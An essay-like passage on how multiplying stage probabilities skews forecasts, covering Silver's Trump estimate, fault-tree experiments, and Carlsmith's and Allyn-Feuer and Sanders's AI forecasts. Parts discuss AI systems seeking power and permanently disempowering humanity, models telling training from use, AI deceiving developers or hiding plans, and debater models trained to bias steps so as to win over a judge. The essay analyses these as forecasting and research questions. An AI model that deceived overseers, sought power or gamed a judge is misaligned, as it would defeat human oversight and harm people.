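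Stage probabilities set too close to 50% could explain the rest of the gap. To raise the forecast from 4.7% to the 10 to 15% that Silver later thought reasonable, the first four stages would each need a probability of about 60 to 67%. He had used the same 50% ceiling for six different hurdles. In Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, the statistician Peter Bruce observes that an event with two possible outcomes doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of happening.

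It is less clear whether Silver left out other routes to the nomination. Yudkowsky thinks this fault didn't matter much here. Arbital does count it as a fault, because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so the sixth stage was hardly a separate hurdle. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) adds that a candidate can lose a stage and stay in the race. Trump came second in Iowa and then won New Hampshire, so whether he passed stage three depends on what "passing" meant. Debaters would have to define each step precisely enough for a judge to tell whether it had happened.

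Mistakes in execution can explain the whole gap, and Silver's defenders are right to that extent. But Silver is a very capable statistician, and his mistakes all lowered the answer. A judge has to deal with the chains that people and models actually build, so the shared direction of their typical errors matters more than whether an ideal forecaster would avoid them.

### Ten steps, each slightly too low

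Silver's numbers were a long way off, but much smaller errors can also add up, as they did for the tunnel. Suppose a forecast has ten steps, each with a true conditional probability of 0.80, and a debater states each as 0.75:

True answer: 0.80¹⁰ = 10.7%

Stated answer: 0.75¹⁰ = 5.6%

The stated answer is about half the true one, although no single number is off by more than five percentage points.

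To catch the error at one step, an opponent could collect comparable cases in which the earlier steps had happened and count how often the next one followed. With 30 cases, a rate of 0.80 predicts 24 successes and a rate of 0.75 predicts 22 or 23, and chance alone moves the count by more than that. The usual standard for a reliable test has two parts. If the true rate is 0.75, the test should wrongly reject it only 5% of the time (the significance level). If the true rate is 0.80, the test should detect the difference 80% of the time (the power). These requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and the number of cases needed is

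n = [1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20)]² ÷ (0.80 − 0.75)²

= (0.849 + 0.336)² ÷ 0.0025

≈ 560

That is for one step, and later steps are even harder because fewer cases reach them. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, only 13% of cases reach the tenth (0.80⁹). The opponent would need to start with about 4,200 cases to have 560 at the tenth step, whereas Alice had 30 tunnels.

This test would have failed to detect even Silver's much larger errors. If Trump had a 68% chance of surviving each of the six stages, his chance of winning the nomination would be 10%, the lower end of what Silver later thought reasonable. By the same formula, distinguishing 68% from Silver's 50% takes about 58 comparable cases per stage, and there had been only 22 nominations of any kind since 1972.

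Long chains would be less worrying if the errors were random. Suppose each of the ten numbers is off by five points and is equally likely to be too high or too low, so that it is either 0.75 or 0.85. A low number multiplies the answer by 0.94 and a high one by 1.06, so one of each nearly cancels out. With five of each, the answer is 10.5%, almost exactly right. Between four and six of the numbers are low about two-thirds of the time, which gives an answer between 9.3% and 11.9%, while all ten are low only once in 1,024 times.

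A debater who wants a low answer can produce that one-in-1,024 result every time. Bob, who wants a high answer, can state 0.85 at every step and get 19.7%. Both debaters would be within five percentage points of the truth at each step, but their final answers would differ by a factor of three and a half. The gap widens as the chain gets longer. On a logarithmic scale, the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps when every error is in the same direction, but only with the square root of that number when the errors are random.

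The debaters don't have to plan any of this, because training will reward whatever produces 0.75 if a judge can't find a flaw in that number and the lower answer wins.

An opponent may do better by attacking all ten probabilities together. If they are all too low by the same amount, 56 cases per step are enough to show it, because the opponent can pool them into one sample of 560. Testing the whole event directly takes even fewer cases. By the same formula, about 195 are enough to tell 5.6% from 10.7%, because a small difference at each step compounds into a roughly twofold difference at the end. But it is hard to find 195 events comparable to a presidential nomination or an undersea tunnel.

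### Missing branches and extra ones

So far the list of steps has been fixed and only the numbers have been wrong. What goes on the list also changes people's answers. Psychologists have studied this with fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people why a car might fail to start. In one comparison, experienced mechanics saw a tree of possible causes with seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. A second group of mechanics saw the same tree without three of the named branches. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", but the mechanics raised that category by only half as much as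 they should have, and people who weren't mechanics did worse.

In a made-up example, the first group puts 30 cars under the three branches and 10 under "all other problems". The second group should then put 40 under "all other problems", but it puts only 25. It assigns the remaining 15 to the causes still on the page, so those causes look more common than they did to the first group. In a debate, Alice could use this effect to make her listed routes seem to cover nearly all the possibilities, and even a judge who knew the subject well would correct for only part of it.

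Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they showed it as two branches. Adding detail to the tree had only a small effect.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people miss the absent branches: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that the categories are ambiguous, and that people trust the tree because it looks authoritative. They identified the first as a broad threat. If that is the main reason, Bob has to name what is missing from Alice's list, because just warning the judge that it may be incomplete won't help much. Neither experiment included an opponent who named the missing causes, so we don't know how far this would correct the judge's estimate.

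Listing more possibilities has the opposite effect. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found in *Support Theory* (1994) that breaking a hypothesis into its parts, which they called unpacking, makes people think it more likely. For example, people judged death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" more probable than death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Unpacking the alternative makes the original hypothesis seem less likely.

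One possible explanation is that people take the list as a hint from the experimenter. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A telephone number gives no hint about family size, but the estimates for the digits still added up to more than 100%. Physicians at Stanford made the same kind of error when they judged the case of a woman admitted to an emergency room.

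The effect isn't universal. When one group judged the probability that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and another group judged the reverse, the two averages added up to less than 100%. The experiments also show only that people are inconsistent, not whether the short description or the long one brings them closer to the truth. The comparison between mechanics didn't use records of why cars fail to start.

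These experiments used lists of alternatives, not chains in which every step must happen, so they don't test Yudkowsky's claim directly. But combined with the third fault he describes, they suggest how two debaters could pull a judge in opposite directions without saying anything false about any item. If a judge never gives any item a probability above 99% or below 1%, Alice can keep the judge's estimate for the tunnel at or below 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) by splitting it into 100 necessary steps. Bob can keep the estimate at or above 63% by listing 100 independent routes to a tunnel.

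Asking the judge for the probability of "no" as well as "yes" wouldn't help. Tversky and Koehler found that people's answers to such a pair add up to 100%, and that the total exceeds 100% when there are three or more possibilities. The excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask how many of 100 such tunnels would open. But the mechanics also estimated frequencies, and they still overlooked the missing branches.

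### What an opponent could do

In August 2015, an opponent of Silver's forecast could have challenged it in several ways without knowing the future. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam point out that every candidate had to get through much the same stages. If all 17 had a 1.6% chance, their chances would add up to 27%, yet somebody had to win. Adding up the chances can reveal more than scoring the forecasts against the outcome. Giving every candidate 1.6% would have produced an average Brier score of 0.057, only slightly worse than the 0.055 from giving each one chance in 17, although only the second set of forecasts adds up to 100%.

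Silver could reasonably have answered that other candidates faced lower hurdles than Trump. But he would then have had to say which of them deserved the other 98%, and his opponent could have compared each one with Trump, who was leading the polls.

The opponent could also have offered a direct base rate. Giving each of the 17 candidates an equal chance puts Trump at about 6%, which is nearly four times Silver's product and ignores Trump's lead in the polls. Past candidates who led the polls in August would be a better comparison, but there had been few of them.

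Bruce notes that Silver's choice of six stages was arbitrary, another weakness that a rival decomposition would have exposed. At 50% per stage, two stages give Trump a 25% chance of the nomination, four give 6%, and seven give 0.8%. Since changing only the number of stages changes the answer thirtyfold, the 50% can't be a real estimate in every version. The judge would have good reason to ask where it came from, but still wouldn't know which version to believe.

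Taking the middle of two rival answers can mislead the judge when one debater exaggerates more than the other. In the ten-step example, with Alice at 5.6% and Bob at 19.7%, the geometric mean is 10.5%, very close to the true 10.7%, but only because both debaters exaggerated by the same amount in opposite directions. If Bob had stated the correct 0.80 at every step, the geometric mean would have been 7.8%, and the judge would have lowered his honest answer because Alice had understated hers.

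## Two long forecasts about AI, checked step by step

Silver's forecast resolved within a year, so his critics knew which way he had erred. Two well-known AI forecasts built from conditional steps are still unresolved. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got 0.4%. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did the same with six premises and put the chance of one kind of AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Both forecasts include a probability for every step, so someone in late 2026 can go through them much as a debate judge would.

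### Ten steps to transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered their paper in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. They summarize the contest's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less". They call this transformative AGI and stress that it is a high standard. An AI that beat people at everything but cost too much would not meet it, and neither would a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities. A debater who points to an impressive AI result from 2026 has therefore not shown that transformative AGI is any closer until they also say what the result cost and which tasks it leaves out.

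For each step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a conditional probability of success by 2043. The table shortens their wording and adds the last two columns.

| Step | Probability | Main support | What a judge could check in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Present facts and judgment | Which tasks current systems can do |
| 2. AIs learn faster than humans | 40% | Judgment | How long current systems take to learn physical skills |
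| 3. Running an AI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Present facts and a trend | Published prices and the cost of completed tasks |
| 4. Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | Present facts and judgment | Robot prices and output |
| 5. Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Present facts and base rates | Current output, and how fast other industries have grown |
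| 6. Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Judgment | Laws in force |
| 7. AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% | Judgment | Accidents and pauses so far |
| 8. War doesn't derail progress | 70% | Base rate | How often comparable wars have begun |
| 9. A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% | Base rate | How often severe pandemics have begun |
| 10. A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | Base rate | How often such depressions have begun |

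The product is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.0040, or 0.4%.

All ten steps are conditional, so the third column shows only the kind of evidence a debater would offer for each number. A judge with limited time can use the arithmetic to decide which steps to check. The last five steps, which cover possible derailments, multiply to 38%, so together they reduce the final probability by a factor of less than three. The first five multiply to 1.1%, and the third step alone reduces the final probability by a factor of about six.

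### The cost of running an AI

Step 3 also looks easiest to check, because AI companies publish their prices. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, getting below $25 an hour would take at least a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency from software and hardware together. They assumed hardware would contribute a factor of 10 to 100.

The hardware assumption is easy to compare with the record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3 times a year. Over the 20 years from 2023 that comes to 1.3²⁰, or about 190, which is above the top of their range. The same paper cites a rate of about 3 times a year for algorithms. If both rates continued, efficiency would grow 3.9 times a year and reach the factor of 100,000 in

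ln(100,000) ÷ ln(3.9) = 8.5 years

or around the end of 2031.

The rate for algorithms is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate based on the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With the effect of cheaper hardware removed, the price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, falls by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, the combined improvement reaches a factor of 100,000 after 16.6 years at the low end of the interval and 5.3 years at the high end. Even the slower rate gets there in 2040, so Bob, who thinks 0.4% is far too low, could argue that step 3 is close to certain.

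Alice, who defends the 0.4%, could answer him from the same literature. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on a benchmark (a standard test) falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the most advanced models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the models are bigger and do more reasoning before they answer. These findings can both be true because last year's best performance gets cheaper even as each year's best models cost more to run.

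The $25 bar applies to an AI that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can track its price today. Such an AI will presumably be expensive at first and then get cheaper. Suppose it initially costs $2,500 for each hour of human work it replaces. If that price fell by a factor of 5 each year, it would reach $25 in 2.9 years. If it fell by a factor of 10, it would take two years. An AI that appeared in 2035 would therefore meet the deadline easily, while one that appeared in 2042 would miss it. So the probability of step 3 depends on *when* step 1 succeeds, but the chain records only whether it succeeds.

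Judges would also have to decide whether "price" means the price per token or the price per task. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and a newer model may use many more tokens on the same task. If an old model charges $10 per million tokens and needs 20,000 of them, the task costs 20 cents. If its successor charges half as much per token but needs 100,000 tokens, the task costs 50 cents, two and a half times as much.

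In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 prices for 3,208 models between February 2024 and August 2026 and built a per-token and a per-task measure. The per-token measure averages a company's list prices for input and output, weighted three to one. The per-task measure multiplies the list price by the number of output tokens the model uses to complete a fixed set of tests. For 66% of the per-task observations, all dated before July 2026, the token count comes from a later measurement. A debater who quotes what a task cost in 2025 may therefore be quoting a 2025 price multiplied by a 2026 token count. This is a reasonable way to fill in missing data, but a judge who looked up the figure would probably mistake it for a record of what somebody paid.

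A third kind of evidence is the cost of work that an AI has finished. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives AI models long jobs to do on a computer. The models took 94.3 minutes and cost $48.4 per job on average, or about $31 per hour of machine time. This rate can't be compared directly with the definition's threshold, although the two numbers are very close, because the definition uses the cost of work that would take a *person* an hour.

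The cost per solved job ranged from $19 for Hunyuan hy4, a cheap Chinese model, to $838 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest. At $25 an hour, $19 would pay a person for 46 minutes and $838 for 33.5 hours. Astra therefore meets the bar on these jobs only if a typical one would take a person most of a working week. But the $838 includes the cost of jobs Astra failed. Running Astra cost $101 on average for a job it solved and $664 for one it didn't. If the failures are left out, a typical job would need to take a person only about four hours for Astra to meet the bar. An employer would count the failures, unless somebody could tell in advance which jobs the model would fail.

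So a judge checking the most factual-looking step in the chain can confirm every number both debaters quote and still be unable to settle it. The debaters would be arguing about which number the definition requires, which a judge can at least assess today. The benchmark also covers only computer work, while the definition covers nearly all valuable tasks.

### A base rate for war

In step 8, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 30% chance that a war derails progress by 2043. Their example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. A debater could estimate a base rate in several ways.

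China has not invaded Taiwan since the Communists took power on the mainland in 1949. With no events to count, a forecaster can use Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible yearly rate as equally likely before looking at the record. Under this rule, after n years without an event, the chance of m more such years is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). Given the 73 years from 1950 to 2022, the chance of no invasion in the next 20 years is 74 ÷ 94, or 79%, so the chance of an invasion is 21%.

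Alternatively, the debater could count wars between great powers. Two world wars began in the 123 years from 1900 to 2022, a rate of 1.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war in 20 years is 1 − (1 − 2/123)²⁰, or 28%. If the Korean War counts as a third, because American and Chinese troops fought each other in it, the chance is 39%.

| What counts | Events | Chance within 20 years |
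|---|---|---|
| Chinese invasions of Taiwan since 1950 | 0 in 73 years | 21% |
| World wars since 1900 | 2 in 123 years | 28% |
| World wars and the Korean War | 3 in 123 years | 39% |

The judge can check each row with a history book, but no row gives the probability needed for step 8, which is the chance that a war begins *and* sets AI back past 2043. With the first two rows, 30% would be too high even if every such war delayed AI that long. With the third, 30% would require about three in four such wars to do so. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could defend their number by adding other kinds of war or by arguing that the danger is greater now than its past average, though the second argument isn't about base rates.

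The rates also come from a world without advanced AI, while step 8 assumes that the first seven steps have succeeded, so somebody has invented the algorithms and chip production has grown enormously. A government that saw a rival about to gain such a technology might be more willing to fight. But if much of the new production were outside Taiwan, a war there would reduce the supply less. We can't tell from the historical record which effect is stronger.

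China has not invaded Taiwan in the more than three years since the paper came out, but that is weak evidence. If the risk is the same every year, a 70% chance of getting through 20 years becomes a 74% chance of getting through the remaining 17 (0.7^(17/20)).

The gap is similar for depressions. One event on the scale of the Great Depression in about a hundred years suggests an 18% chance of another within 20 years. Step 10 puts the chance of a depression delaying AI beyond 2043 at only 5%, which implies that fewer than a third of such depressions would cause that delay. That may well be right, but the judge can't test it with only one case to study.

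### Numbers that nobody can check

A judge can't check the numbers for steps 1, 2 and 7, even indirectly. There are many facts about what AI systems could do in 2026, but no past cases in which people came this close to general intelligence and then did or didn't invent the rest. There are also no past cases of AI itself causing a delay long enough to matter in 2043.

An exchange about step 1 on the Effective Altruism Forum shows what debaters could do instead. Under the post *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a commenter asked what the 60% chance referred to, and whether it implied a 40% chance that no algorithm in 2043 would be good enough, no matter how much time and computing power it had. One of the paper's two authors replied that it referred to algorithms able to learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". He added that estimates above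 60% were completely reasonable, though he struggled to justify anything near 100%.

An opponent can use his answer to challenge the forecast. If step 1 already requires realistic amounts of time and computing power, then achieving it would also mean a good deal of progress on steps 2 and 3, which are about learning time and running cost. Their probabilities given step 1 should then be fairly high, yet they are the two lowest in the chain. Alice could reply that a realistic amount of computing power may still cost far more than $25 an hour. But the judge can see from the wording alone, without any knowledge of AI, that the steps overlap.

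The exchange also revealed a crux, a sub-question whose answer would change someone's view of the main question. The commenter thought an AI could learn physical skills quickly because thousands of copies can practise in parallel. The author agreed with nearly all of this but thought learning from the real world would slow the copies down. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, had a perfect simulation of the game and immediate feedback on who had won. Self-driving cars have neither, and he observed that they were learning more slowly than human teenagers, despite huge investment.

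A judge can look up how much driving those systems needed. How far the comparison extends to other work, such as his example of teaching children to swim, is still a matter of judgment, but a narrower one than whether step 2 deserves 40%. He also said that the 40% depends heavily on the date, since an AGI invented in 2038 would leave little time for training. The cost step depends on timing in the same way.

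### Two readings of the same evidence

We can recompute the product for a judge who accepts Bob's reading of this evidence and for one who accepts Alice's. The revised probabilities below are illustrative.

| | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Bob's reading | Alice's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Algorithms | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 2. Fast learning | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| 3. Under $25 an hour | 16% | 80% | 8% |
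| 4–10. All other steps together | 10.4% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Product | 0.4% | 5.3% | 0.2% |

Bob expects prices to keep falling as they have for a fixed level of performance, and he thinks an algorithm that passes step 1 will usually learn fast and run cheaply. Alice thinks the rising price of the most advanced models is a better guide, so she halves the 16%. Their answers differ by a factor of 27, although both accept the same published prices.

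Bob still can't get far above 5% by arguing about the first three steps. Even if all three were certain, his answer would be only 10.4% because of the other seven. To go higher, he would also have to dispute the estimates for robots and chips, perhaps by arguing that cheap AI researchers would speed up both. With 85% for robots and 80% for chips and power, his answer rises to 13%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that anything above 10% seems to require unreasonably high probabilities, and a judge who considered Bob's numbers one at a time might well find each of them unreasonably high.

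### Is the chain too long?

The forum commenter's main complaint was that the argument is "very unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning it requires too many things to go right together. If the algorithms turn out much better than the brain's, the hardware can be worse than expected and the AI may still be cheap enough. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above its average as 1/2⁵, or 3%, because each quantity has an even chance of being above its own average. The right answer is 50%, since a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. He later softened the point because the paper discusses AI that is much more efficient than the brain and gives that possibility a central role in step 3.

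The author replied that he and his co-author had multiplied conditional probabilities, and so had allowed for progress on one step helping the others. This addresses correlation between the steps but not the commenter's example, where the five quantities can be fully independent. In that case each conditional probability is exactly one half, and the 3% is the correct probability that all five are above average. The mistake is to assume that all five must be above average for the sum to be high. The dispute is therefore about the completeness claim, and a judge could ask Alice, for each step, whether unusual success elsewhere would make that step unnecessary.

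Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate the suspicion that their framework is a trick for producing small numbers. When they ran it for 2100 instead of 2043, they got 41%. Ten steps must average about 91% each to multiply to 41%, compared with 58% in the forecast for 2043. This result is good evidence that the two are willing to assign high probabilities, and unwillingness to do so is one of the faults in Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy. It doesn't show that the numbers for 2043 are right, or that every step is necessary at either date.

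The commenter also doubted that this kind of method would have done well on historical examples, though he said a good record would outweigh his objections. The author has done well in forecasting contests, including one on technology, but advised against giving those results much weight and attributed them mostly to common sense, time and luck.

niplav (2024) ran one small test of multiplying steps, and cites both AI chains as examples of the method. GPT-4 answered 100 Metaculus questions that had resolved after its training data ended. Its average log score was −0.439 when it gave a probability directly, and −0.206 when it listed necessary conditions, gave each a conditional probability and multiplied them. A log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so values nearer zero are better. If these are natural logarithms, the scores correspond to typical probabilities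 of 64% and 81%.

niplav had expected the opposite result and now thinks that multiplying does push answers towards zero but that the extra thinking more than makes up for it. The direct prompt told the model to give only a number, so the comparison can't separate the value of splitting the question from the value of reasoning about it at all.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report, written at Open Philanthropy, is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith worries that, because power is useful for almost any goal, systems with faulty goals might seek it and leave humanity permanently without control. Each premise below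 concerns the period up to 2070 and assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | What a judge could check in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | What current systems can do and what they cost |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Spending on AI and the demand for it |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | How current models behave in tests |
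| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with damage of, say, over $1 trillion | 65% | The damage so far |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Nothing direct |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Nothing, since it is a judgment of value |

The product is 5.1%. Premise 6 is unusual in a forecast because no event will settle it. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Whether permanent loss of control amounts to that is an ethical question, which debaters can argue about as well today as in 2070.

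The $1 trillion threshold makes premise 4 easier to resolve, since people could add up the damage, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the premise's probability, which Carlsmith puts at 65%. He warns that he is putting subjective probabilities on imprecise claims in a long argument.

Some of Carlsmith's premises can be restated in terms closer to what researchers can test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) sets its own claims beside those premises. One of the review's claims is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A judge could look at experiments on whether current models can tell training from use. But the review says its claims are not identical to Carlsmith's. A model might know that it is in training without understanding how to gain power over people, so a debater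 who proved the review's claim would still have to argue for Carlsmith's premise.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%, but he didn't give new probabilities for the premises. He could have doubled his answer by raising premise 3 alone from 40% to 80%, which would mean he had dramatically changed his mind about how hard it is to build safe systems. Or he could have raised each of the first five premises by about 15% of its value, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, which gives an overall product of 10.4%. An opponent would find the second revision much harder to attack, because no premise moves by more than 12 percentage points.

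### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft of the report. Twelve of them, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, let it publish their comments, two anonymously. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

A shared list of premises should make it possible to find where such a disagreement comes from. If two reviewers gave similar answers to five premises and very different answers to the sixth, they would know to argue about the sixth. But the most worried reviewer must have differed from Carlsmith on at least four. A product of probabilities can't be larger than the smallest of them, so that reviewer's total of above 77% requires more than 77% for every premise. Carlsmith gave 65% or less to four of the six, so the reviewer must have been more pessimistic than he was about the technology, the difficulty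 of making it safe, the damage and the loss of control.

At the other end, six probabilities that multiply to 0.00002% average about 8% each. If the disagreement with Carlsmith came from a single premise, such as premise 5, its probability would have to be about one in 640,000, which is extraordinary confidence about an unprecedented event.

This pattern suggests that the reviewers applied a general view of AI risk to most of the premises. The premises are logically separate, but the same belief can affect several of them. For example, someone who thinks advanced AI will be very hard to understand has a reason to assign higher probabilities to premises 3, 4 and 5. The structure still helped somewhat. Readers can see that nobody reached 77% by disputing only the date at which the technology arrives, and they can compare premise-by-premise numbers more easily than whole essays. But two readers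 who differ on premise 3 still have to argue about a long-range forecast, with no agreed way to split it further.

In a debate, Bob would try to find the belief behind several of these answers, then ask what present evidence bears on it. It is unclear whether he could find a belief that a judge can check.

### Carlsmith's replies to his critics

Some reviewers objected to the structure itself. Carlsmith lists six things that must go wrong for a catastrophe, but someone could instead list the things that must go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. If each list had six items and a judge gave each item 50%, the risk would be 1.6% using the first list and 98.4% using the second.

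In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced the report, Carlsmith accepted that multiplying the probabilities of stages raises real questions. He replied that people may not notice how many separate things a claim requires if it is left whole, and he didn't think the solution was to stop breaking claims down. As a first step, he added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, once as a case for catastrophe and once as a case against it. A debate judge could ask a debater to restate a forecast in the same two ways and give a probability for each. If the two probabilities don't add up to 100%, the judge has found an inconsistency without knowing anything about the future.

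A commenter in the same discussion objected more simply that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident to them. A debater can make this objection to any small probability reached by multiplying the probabilities of several premises. It makes the judge consider the answer as a whole, but it doesn't identify a faulty premise, and the judge's sense of what counts as too confident is no easier to check than the premises.

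Carlsmith also allowed for scenarios that don't quite fit his six premises by adding "maybe by a percentage point or two" to his total. He called the adjustment especially unprincipled, but it is still useful to a judge because it puts a number on the completeness claim, and an opponent can dispute that number. Adding one or two points to 5% increases it by a fifth to two-fifths. The same allowance would change Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate far more. Adding one percentage point for routes that skip one of their ten steps would raise it from 0.4% to 1.4% and make their paper's title false.

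## Near-term questions chosen to inform a forecast for 2100

Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about premises that may take decades to resolve. A debater can also say in advance how much an earlier event would change the forecast. For example, Bob might say that if the two governments sign a tunnel treaty before 2030, his estimate for 2050 will rise from 20% to 35%. Whether they sign by then is an *indicator question*, one that resolves early and gives evidence about a later outcome. The answer is still a forecast today, but a judge will be able to check it by 2030.

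In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the indicator questions most useful for forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The team, which included Tetlock, worked at the Forecasting Research Institute.

### From an interview to a question that can resolve

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people alive. The interviewer then asked which event with at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, would raise that probability the most. The interviewer usually repeated the question for two later dates, so each interview produced a path of increasingly strong warning signs. The researchers offered $1,000 for the questions that turned out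 to be most valuable. Even so, interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events over milder, more likely ones.

Few of the suggestions were precise enough to resolve. One expert's warning sign was an AI system doing something deceptive that an investigation found was no mistake. The team's question writers turned this into three possible routes to a "yes" by 2030:

- An inquiry into an unintended action by a leading company's AI reports that the AI deceived its developers or users, or may have done so.
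- A leading company's AI causes at least $10,000 of damage by an unintended action, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plan.
- A leading company publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively.

Some of the thresholds are based on existing records. One question covers AI systems that shut people out of ordinary life, and a country can meet its threshold if AI keeps at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. That is about twice the share of voting-age Americans who can't vote because of a felony conviction, which is about 2.5%.

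Other suggestions were hard to turn into questions about observable facts. One expert suggested the arrival of the APS systems described in Carlsmith's report, which became the question of whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that one existed. A judge could easily check what Carlsmith had said, but the debaters could still argue about whether he was right. Many of the other questions have the same weakness because they depend on a panel of experts.

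The interviews produced 75 questions, too many to study carefully. Eight superforecasters therefore spent about a minute on each, and five people who knew the experts' views stood in for the experts. In the main survey, the superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, spending about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts rated three or six questions each.

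The quick round was a poor guide to what the experts would value. The team had included one question chosen at random from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half. That question, about AI systems buying goods on their own, came second among the experts' questions for 2030, so the team may have dropped better questions.

### The value of a question

An indicator question is valuable if its answer is likely to change someone's forecast by a lot. A question about an event that almost certainly won't happen has little value, even if the event would change the forecast completely, and so does a question about a likely event that wouldn't affect the forecast.

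Let U be the distant outcome and C the indicator event. Suppose Alice gives U a 5% chance and C a 20% chance. Her forecast for U will rise to 13% if C happens and fall to 3% if it doesn't.

| | Chance | Alice's new forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C happens | 20% | 13% | 8 points up |
| C doesn't happen | 80% | 3% | 2 points down |

The value of the question is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

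0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points

McCaslin and colleagues measured the change differently, because a move from 0.1% to 1% matters more than a move from 50% to 50.9%. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If a forecast moves from p to q, the divergence in bits is

q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For Alice, this is 0.0688 bits if C happens and 0.0070 bits if it doesn't, so the expected value is

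0.2 × 0.0688 + 0.8 × 0.0070 ≈ 0.019 bits

Alice would learn the most from being told whether U itself will happen. At a starting forecast of 5%, that would give her 0.286 bits of information on average. Learning about C would therefore resolve about 7% of her uncertainty about U. McCaslin and colleagues report this percentage, which lets them compare people who start from very different forecasts.

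### A check that a judge can run today

Alice's two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each, must average back to her original forecast:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

Here, 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%, so her numbers are coherent. If she had said 4.5% instead of 3%, the average would be 6.2%, and she would have to change at least one of her four numbers. Equivalently, the upward and downward changes to her forecast must cancel out on average, so if Alice expects it to be higher next year, she should raise it now.

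The judge needs only arithmetic for this check and can run it long before C resolves. The researchers asked for only three of the four numbers, so they ran a weaker version, which checks that P(C) × P(U given C) is no larger than P(U). It can't be larger because U following C is only one of the ways U can happen. If Alice gave C a 20% chance, and U a 30% chance if C happened, this route alone would give U a 6% chance, more than her total of 5%.

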